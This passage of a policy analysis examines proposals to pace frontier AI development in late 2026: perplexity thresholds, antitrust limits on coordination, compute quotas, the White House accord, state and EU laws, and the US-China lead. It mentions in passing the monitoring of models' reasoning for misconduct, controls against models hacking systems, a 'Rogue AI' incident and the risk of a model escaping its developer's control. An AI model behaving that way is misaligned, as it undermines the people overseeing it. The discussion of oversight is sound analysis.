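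Scores are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measured these scores on its own internal code, which its rivals do not have. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80, the one that divides it into 100 tokens scores 0.8 and the one that divides it into 80 scores 1.0. Evaluators could avoid both problems by measuring the loss per character on a shared text, which they would have to keep secret so that nobody could train on it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI raised the problem of comparison, while researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

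More seriously, as Pachocki acknowledges, perplexity does not measure progress after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason at length makes it far more capable without lowering its score. Two companies could both stop at 0.75, and one could then spend a year on reinforcement learning and build a much more capable model while obeying the limit. Perplexity also does not show how a model compares with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, which were plainly not smarter than humans.

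Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors. He quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better basis for pacing than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity would reflect those gains, at least in pretraining.

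OpenAI says that developers should have to show at the first threshold that they can monitor their models. At present they rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and Pachocki suggests that the industry should not pass the threshold until it has, for example, a successor to that method. He did not give a number or date for the threshold. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman presented three pacing proposals under discussion in the industry to employees, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to reach agreement with the other developers.

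### Why rivals cannot simply agree

American competition law is one obstacle to coordination between developers. OpenAI asks developers to work together on common standards. In September, Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price-fixing, without hearing any justification, and judge others by their effect on competition. An agreement among developers to delay better models or cap their quality would deprive customers of something they would otherwise get, and might be illegal even if the developers meant well. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition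 was bad for safety, and said such arguments should be made to Congress. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled.

Companies that break antitrust law risk criminal charges and claims for three times the damage they caused. Each can still lawfully decide alone to wait, as Anthropic did. They can also jointly ask Congress for a law, since the courts protect lobbying, and they can publish safety research for everyone to use. A public offer to wait if a rival waits is riskier. The chief executive of Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, used a call with investors to invite a competitor to stop a price war. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis in 2006, even though the competitor had not accepted.

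Congress could protect a pacing agreement from antitrust claims by passing a narrow exemption. The exemption would list the permitted subjects, such as waiting periods and limits on training, and exclude prices, wages and customers. A public authority would have to approve the agreement and attend the meetings, and the exemption would expire unless Congress renewed it. The Defense Production Act already gives the government a similar power. It can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment.

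An exemption would let developers agree to slow down but would not make them do so, and any developer that stayed out could keep racing. A law imposing the same wait on every developer would solve both problems, because it would bind all of them whether or not they agreed. That would explain Amodei's shift from coordination in September to legislation in November. Such a law would also answer Sacks's suspicion of a cartel, since the companies would not have agreed to anything among themselves, though he would still have other objections.

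### Plans from outside the companies

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* appeared about a week after the open letter of July 2026. The group, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, drafted the plan in less than a week and calls it tentative, but it is more specific than anything the companies have offered. Under the plan, the government would start with simple rules and move to more demanding ones as it gains experience.

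The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, during which developers would have to use all their compute to serve customers. They would keep earning money but have no compute left for training. The government could later replace the pause with quotas that let training resume. Developers would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

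Quotas require a way to distinguish safety research from other research, and many projects are both. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from the computing power reserved for safety research. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be funding work that benefited its competitors. The government would set the share at about 5% at first, in case companies misused it, and raise it once the rules worked. A company could also get around the quota by buying training data that a customer had produced with the company's own models, so the plan would bar companies from buying such data and from training on customers' records.

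Instead of setting quotas, the government could bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finishes training. That wait is three times as long as the longest one Amodei suggests at the outset. The public would usually have a model before its maker could use it to build the next one, the reverse of the normal order.

The group would prefer a ceiling on risk if the government could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work causes a catastrophe, and the government would forbid any company to exceed a limit of, for example, 1% a month. Three companies at that limit for 17 months would together have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. The group acknowledges that this is high, noting that American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but its illustration assumes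 that racing at full speed would carry a 75% risk. A ceiling would reward any method that made AI safer, while quotas reward only slowness. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate such risks, and companies would press assessors for low numbers. A quota or a nine-month rule would be easier to enforce in the next few years, even if a perfect risk ceiling would be better.

The group's members disagree about whether the government should slow companies sharply now or wait until AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They all favour trying a moderate slowdown immediately. They respond to the fear that China would take the lead by arguing that the United States could speed up again if necessary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also finds a slowdown more compatible with keeping the US lead than many people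 assume.

Other proposals are meant to make society harder to hurt. *The Launch Sequence*, a 2025 collection of such projects from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, includes using AI to rewrite widely used software in programming languages that rule out common security flaws, and sequencing genetic material from sources such as wastewater to look for new pathogens. A good argument for putting this work first is that better software and earlier warning of epidemics protect against every model, including foreign and stolen ones, and don't require companies to trust their rivals.

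Resilience helps less against a model that escapes its developer's control and looks for weaknesses nobody has thought of, and rewriting the world's software takes years. Resilience is compatible with pacing, which Leicht describes as going faster when security and resilience are adequate and slower when they are not. Each successful defence would therefore give the government a reason to allow faster development. A 90-day wait would be more useful if somebody used it to repair the flaws the new model had found.

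### Critics who want a stronger brake

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the companies are offering almost nothing. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. He compares Amodei's offer to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

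By the same calculation, the proposed legal wait would add between 360 and 540 days. Häggström gives Amodei some credit for proposing it, but objects that Anthropic will not adopt it without a guarantee that its competitors will too. In his view, a company that may be about to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever others do.

Anthropic could probably go further than it has without falling far behind. If a new model makes research 1.25 times as fast, a 90-day wait sets the company back 18 days per generation, less than half the six weeks it has just accepted. If the speedup is much larger, the wait sets the company back further, but the danger it is meant to prevent is also greater. Häggström's demand that Anthropic stop altogether is harder to defend, because Alexander's point about researchers and compute moving to competitors applies to it in full.

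In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's response to Amodei's essay. He welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then make a serious attempt at an international agreement. Amodei also wants to negotiate with China, but he rejects a pause because he expects good engineering at a slower pace to achieve more. They disagree mainly because they have different views of how hard alignment is. If another year or two would nearly solve it, as Amodei hopes, domestic rules could be enough.

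In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it. He grants that careful work solves most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. These points matter more if the federal minimum is weak, because states and courts could then make up for some of what it lacks. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

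### Critics who fear the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes the opposite complaint. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off.

The June essay addressed this briefly. Amodei would limit the power to block a model to the four dangers he listed and add protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he did not explain what that protection would be. Congress could require published reasons, short deadlines and a quick appeal to a court. It could also favour rules that leave officials little to decide. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute quota applies to every frontier company equally, while a government could use risk assessments to punish one it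 disliked. A fixed waiting period has the same advantage as a quota, but Amodei would let the agency lengthen it substantially, and a president might use that power against a company they disliked.

Sacks objects to the companies' influence over the rules. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he says Anthropic's lobbyists want Congress to regulate every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Frontier models now use about 100 times as much, so the rules would also cover much smaller companies. A start-up that adapted a freely available model above that threshold might have to comply in full.

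If Sacks describes the lobbying correctly, it conflicts with Amodei's statement that his principles are for companies at or near the frontier. A low threshold can be reasonable if it only decides who must take a quick test, since efficient new methods may produce dangerous models with less compute, but it is hard to justify for audits and resident evaluators. Legislators can protect small firms. California's law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and European guidance generally treats a company that modifies a model as the maker of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

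OhmyNews also finds the timing suspicious, because Amodei renewed his appeal just after Google's Gemini 4 had, by some assessments, overtaken Claude and ChatGPT in coding and other areas. A rule that held every developer in place would benefit a company that has lost the lead, but the waiting period starts only when a developer finishes a much more capable model. It would therefore delay the fastest-improving developer most, and Anthropic would have to wait too if it regained the lead.

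## Common rules for all developers: the White House accord, federal testing and state laws

A law that holds every developer to the same standard can make waiting the better choice even for a company that distrusts its rivals. Suppose a regulator in the strict prisoner's dilemma fines any company that releases before finishing its tests, and the fine lowers that company's payoff by 1.5 points. If company B waits, company A gets 3 by waiting and 2.5, instead of 4, by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by waiting and 0.5, instead of 2, by releasing. Waiting is better in both cases, so both companies wait.

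The fine has to be likely as well as large. If the regulator catches only one early release in three, the expected fine is 0.5 points and both companies go back to releasing early. The fine also has to apply to both companies. If it applied only to A, A would wait and get 1 point while B released early and got 4, which is worse for A than having no law.

In December 2026 the American federal government was relying on voluntary arrangements. The binding rules came from a few states and the European Union (EU).

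### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's call for a slower pace, Trump and six executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the six executives as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and AMD's Lisa Su attended the meeting but did not sign.

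The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the main clauses. Each company commits itself to "four layers of controls and audits":

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do, and whether they are aligned, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
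- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** independently assesses the same controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the team and the auditors, and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. In a final clause, they accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and committed to the steps whether or not that happens.

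The first layer covers training as well as release, so it applies to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. But the clauses contain no capability threshold and no duty to stop. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a weak control that worked as designed would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and no single method of testing, which leaves each company to choose its own auditor.

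The four layers include no outside overseer. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the force's duties as coordinating federal policy and writing a report within 120 days, by 1 February 2027, and does not include inspecting companies among them.

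Members of the force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then too. Until those dates pass, it will be hard to tell whether the accord has changed what the companies do.

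A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", and that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound. The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, so falsely claiming to have been audited would be risky. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause suggests that a company could openly withdraw from the accord without that risk.

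The board committee may give the accord more force than its text does. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, shareholders can sue directors who ignore warnings about a critical risk. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Boeing's directors faced such a suit, partly because no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million in 2021. An auditor's written warning to a committee would be good evidence in a similar suit against an AI company's directors, though the damages would compensate the company, not the public.

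In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. The best argument for the accord is that six companies accepted outside audits within weeks, while Congress had passed nothing comparable. However, it does not slow any of them down, except through the work of running the controls. The regular meetings also carry some legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to pace development.

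### Testing before release, and an industry standards body

The administration had already brought back a form of government testing. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that set up a review of "covered frontier models" before release. PPC Land (2026) calls this a full circle in 17 months, except that the new review is voluntary. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists protecting computer systems against attack and reducing burdensome regulation among the order's goals.

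Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, according to Fortune (2026), and the Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed it but had some criticism. By early August the government had settled the terms with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The government can test a model for up to 30 days before its public release.

The scheme delays a company only if its model is otherwise ready for sale. A developer that lets the government test the model during the company's own final tests may lose no time, and it can keep using the model to build the next one while it waits. The larger benefit is probably information, because government experts know classified details of weapons and cyberattacks that companies cannot test for, and a single tester with access to several companies' models can compare them. But if the tests find a serious danger, the developer still decides whether to release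 the model.

Hassabis has proposed an industry standards body, but it does not yet exist. The accord's regular meetings are the nearest existing arrangement, but the accord gives them no power to discipline anyone. Such power would make a large difference. American stockbrokers have a private body of this kind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. It works because federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong. If membership of an AI body were voluntary, the developer that most needed discipline could stay out, and the members would face penalties that it did not, like company A in the example of the one-sided fine.

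### What the binding rules require

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Besides publishing a safety framework and following it, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must:

- publish a report on each new frontier model;
- tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days;
- regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

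The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million.

SB 53 makes developers' conduct visible, including some of the internal use of models that lets a company build a hidden lead, but it hardly slows anyone. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect. The law allowed this because a company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, since the state can fine a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a modest one.

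New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties are similar, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeated violation can cost $3 million. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, which was the provision most likely to delay a model's release.

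Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits in addition to the usual plans and incident reports. Like the accord, it involves outside reviewers, but companies cannot withdraw from it as they can from the accord. An audit would delay a model only if the developer had to wait for the result or fix the problems found before releasing it. California has since created a process for validating AI auditors, which Crowell & Moring compares to the accord's third layer. This process could help prevent companies from picking lenient examiners.

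The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act puts the heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. These developers must test the models, reduce their risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to run its own evaluations, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of a voluntary code under the Act, promising to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

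These powers can delay a release in Europe, but they do much less to slow the race to develop AI. Google brought Bard to the EU nearly four months later than to the United States and Britain, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised concerns. In the meantime, Google kept competing with OpenAI everywhere else. A company could also train a new model in the United States and use it there for research while the Commission kept it off the European market. The threat of being kept out would slow development only if losing European customers would hurt the company more than falling behind its competitors.

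### The administration's case, and the fight over state laws

Trump rejected the September appeals on 14 September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes his post, in which he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House unveiled the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

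The administration has opposed even state laws that would not slow any developer. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Seven months after the letter, the president signed an accord that asks companies for internal controls and outside audits, so his administration accepts some safety checks but opposes letting states require them.

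Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump issued an executive order telling the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would already be invalid where they conflict with federal rules.

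Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The article also shows that pressure can work without a court victory. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. The Justice Department has since given the work of its AI task force to a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, whose duties include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

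The industry argues for preemption on grounds of cost. States considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the association's head, Matt Schruers, said at a debate on 1 December that conflicting rules burden small businesses most.

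That argument is fair for AI laws in general but weak for the few that govern frontier developers. Those laws exempt small companies from their heaviest duties, and California and New York require much the same documents. A single national rule would fit the case for binding every competitor, but only if it imposed actual requirements. Preempting state laws without setting a federal standard would remove the few binding duties that exist.

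### Bills in Congress in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would go further than any state law. It would apply to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP. A new official in the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess them, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power could stop a developer before it released anything. But the word "imminent" suggests that the power is meant for emergencies, so it would do little to slow development in ordinary times.

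In return, the original bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects to a three-year bar because "three years is a lifetime in AI". In November Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would let states keep more protective laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, but not the waiting period that Amodei wants. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

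Other bills have made less progress. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes a typical failure. On 16 September the Republican John Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track a bill requiring an emergency shutdown switch in advanced models. His fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions. Limiting the bill's definition to frontier models would address Paul's objection. Kennedy refused Paul's offer of a committee to study the risks because it could mean more delay.

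Warner and two other Democrats introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. By 1 October, a Republican objection had stopped Warner's AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Two days earlier, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on a joint bill had also stalled.

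Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, would rely on liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes his plan to make companies pay for damage done by agents they designed recklessly, and to let prosecutors charge companies that knew of the danger and took no reasonable precautions. He rejects an antitrust exemption and any role for the companies in writing the rules. Liability applies to every developer and does not require a regulator to judge how fast is too fast. However, a court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst accidents. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, raising an already high risk of ruin did not make players more careful, which is a small reason to doubt that the threat of damages would be enough.

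These bills will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

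## Whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down

The most common objection to slowing AI development in the United States is that China would take the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that America was "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts". How much a slowdown would weaken the US position depends on the size of its lead and on how Chinese developers have stayed so close with far less compute.

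### How long the lead is

Researchers usually measure the American lead by how long ago the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese ones do now. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score per model. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored 146.8, so DeepSeek was about seven and a half months behind. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by 7 months on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

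Government testers get similar results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025.

Some rankings make the lead look much smaller. The Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. But UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the frontier in cyber capabilities, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations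 described that gap as closer to six months. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March the best Chinese model had 1,464 points on Arena and the best American one 1,503. On that scale, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. People comparing answers to everyday questions may not notice differences that show up in harder work.

The estimates in months are also rough. Epoch AI's margin of error for DeepSeek-V3.2's score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier score rises by 14 points a year, so that margin covers more than five months. Release dates also understate the lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them. The gap may have grown in the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that it could reach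 nine months, and that the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index, compared with 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. A recent change to that index lowered the Chinese scores slightly.

### How Chinese developers keep up

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It starts from an American lead of six to seven months and examines why the lead is not larger. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress estimates that this advantage alone should put them 13 months ahead, based on how capability has risen with compute in the past.

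ChinaTalk attributes the difference to fast-following, which means staying close behind a leader by learning from its models, methods and published results. It concludes that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast-following.

The best-documented form of fast-following is distillation. A developer prompts one model and uses the answers to train another, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the Senate. Many companies do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models, as CNAS (2026) notes. American developers object when competitors distill their models in breach of the terms of service.

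Distillation saves effort because the follower can train on good solutions that the leader had to find through reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a study in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

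Chinese developers also benefit from waiting. They can adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and they can buy training data and practice tasks months later for much less. They get some information through research posts, gossip, and spying.

Specialists disagree about how much distillation matters. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the effect of the campaigns Anthropic reported as very mixed. Brookings points to Chinese laboratories' published innovations and argues that there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model. The Institute for Progress bases its estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments, because there is little other evidence. If Chinese engineers are better than expected at using scarce chips, their laboratories would still save some of the time now credited to copying, even if American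 laboratories slowed down.

New defences should help to show how much distillation matters. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways round the defences. Resellers still offer access to Claude in China, and customers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses. If the defences keep working and distillation is as important as the Institute for Progress believes, the American lead should grow during 2027. But new limits on chips took effect at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell which caused any change.

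### What a cut in compute would cost

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government limits developers' compute or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

Suppose the compute used in the largest AI training runs grows fivefold a year and American developers have to halve theirs. They would return to their old level after *t* years, where 5^*t* = 2, so *t* = ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43, or about five months. Fivefold growth is a long-run average, and the current rate may differ. With fourfold growth the delay would be six months, and with threefold growth nearly eight.

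The Institute for Progress's figures imply a smaller loss. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each halving of the advantage would shorten the lead by about 3.25 months. The five-month figure counts only growth in compute, but researchers also improve models by finding better methods, which shortens the time needed to recover.

The table applies the 3.25-month figure to larger cuts. Nobody knows whether copying closes a constant share of the gap or saves Chinese developers a fixed amount of time, so the table shows results under both assumptions.

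| American frontier compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying closes half the gap | Lead if copying saves 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now (16 times China's) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut to half | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Cut to a quarter | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |
| Cut to a tenth | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | None |

ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore holds for a halving but looks doubtful for the strictest plans. The AI Futures Project's quota would let developers use at most 5% of their compute to make models more capable. If they now use half, the quota would cut that share tenfold.

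Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that the effect of safety measures on the race was "too small to matter". That claim is more plausible for the measures being discussed then than for the quotas and waiting periods proposed in 2026.

The calculation leaves out several things:

- Researchers need compute for experiments, so a cut would also slow the discovery of better methods and cost more than the table shows.
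- A single cut costs time once, but a waiting period costs time with every generation. If a 90-day wait cost American developers 180 days a year, it would use up a lead of six and a half months in about 13 months, unless Chinese progress slowed too.
- Compute counts for most when one project controls it, as AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out. China could narrow the gap by pooling chips that its companies now use separately.

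A complete American halt would give China more opportunity to catch up. On these estimates, Chinese developers could match the existing American models in six or seven months by copying them. To surpass those models, they would have to rely on their own compute, and without copying they would need about 13 months just to reach the same level. They might surpass the American models sooner than that, since a copied model is a good starting point for their own training.

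### Why delaying releases could leave the lead intact

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American developers keep building at full speed but hold new models back longer for safety tests. Chinese developers cannot distil a model that they cannot use, so the delay also holds back their copying, even though it seems to give China time to catch up.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it at once, and a Chinese company matches it six and a half months later by copying it. If the American company waits until July to release the model, copying starts in July and the Chinese company catches up the following January. Delaying the release stops helping after about 13 months, when Chinese developers could have reached the same level with their own compute.

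| Time the model is held back | American lead in finished models | American lead in released models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 9.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1 month |

A delay of up to six months would therefore leave the public lead unchanged and lengthen the real one. This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that copying accounts for all the time Chinese developers save and that nobody steals the model before its release. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue from the delay, but not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

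Developers could still use their unreleased models during a delay, which is a drawback of any check at the point of sale. A long delay would therefore protect the public more from misuse than from a model that gets out of its developer's control.

### Chips and rented computing

Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it slows down. If the United States leads because of compute, as the estimates above suggest, limiting China's compute makes it less likely that slowing down would lose that lead.

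China depends heavily on American technology. The United States and its allies have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chip-making machines and fast memory, and 80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will still supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute at the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others and rent many in foreign data centres.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule aimed mainly at renting. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out how it works:

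- **Rented compute.** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives a company based in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its work.
- **Customer checks.** Suppliers have to find out who will use the computing power. If the data centre will not say, they have to resolve the doubt before they ship.
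- **Smuggling routes.** Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence.
- **Chip factories.** Tighter checks make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

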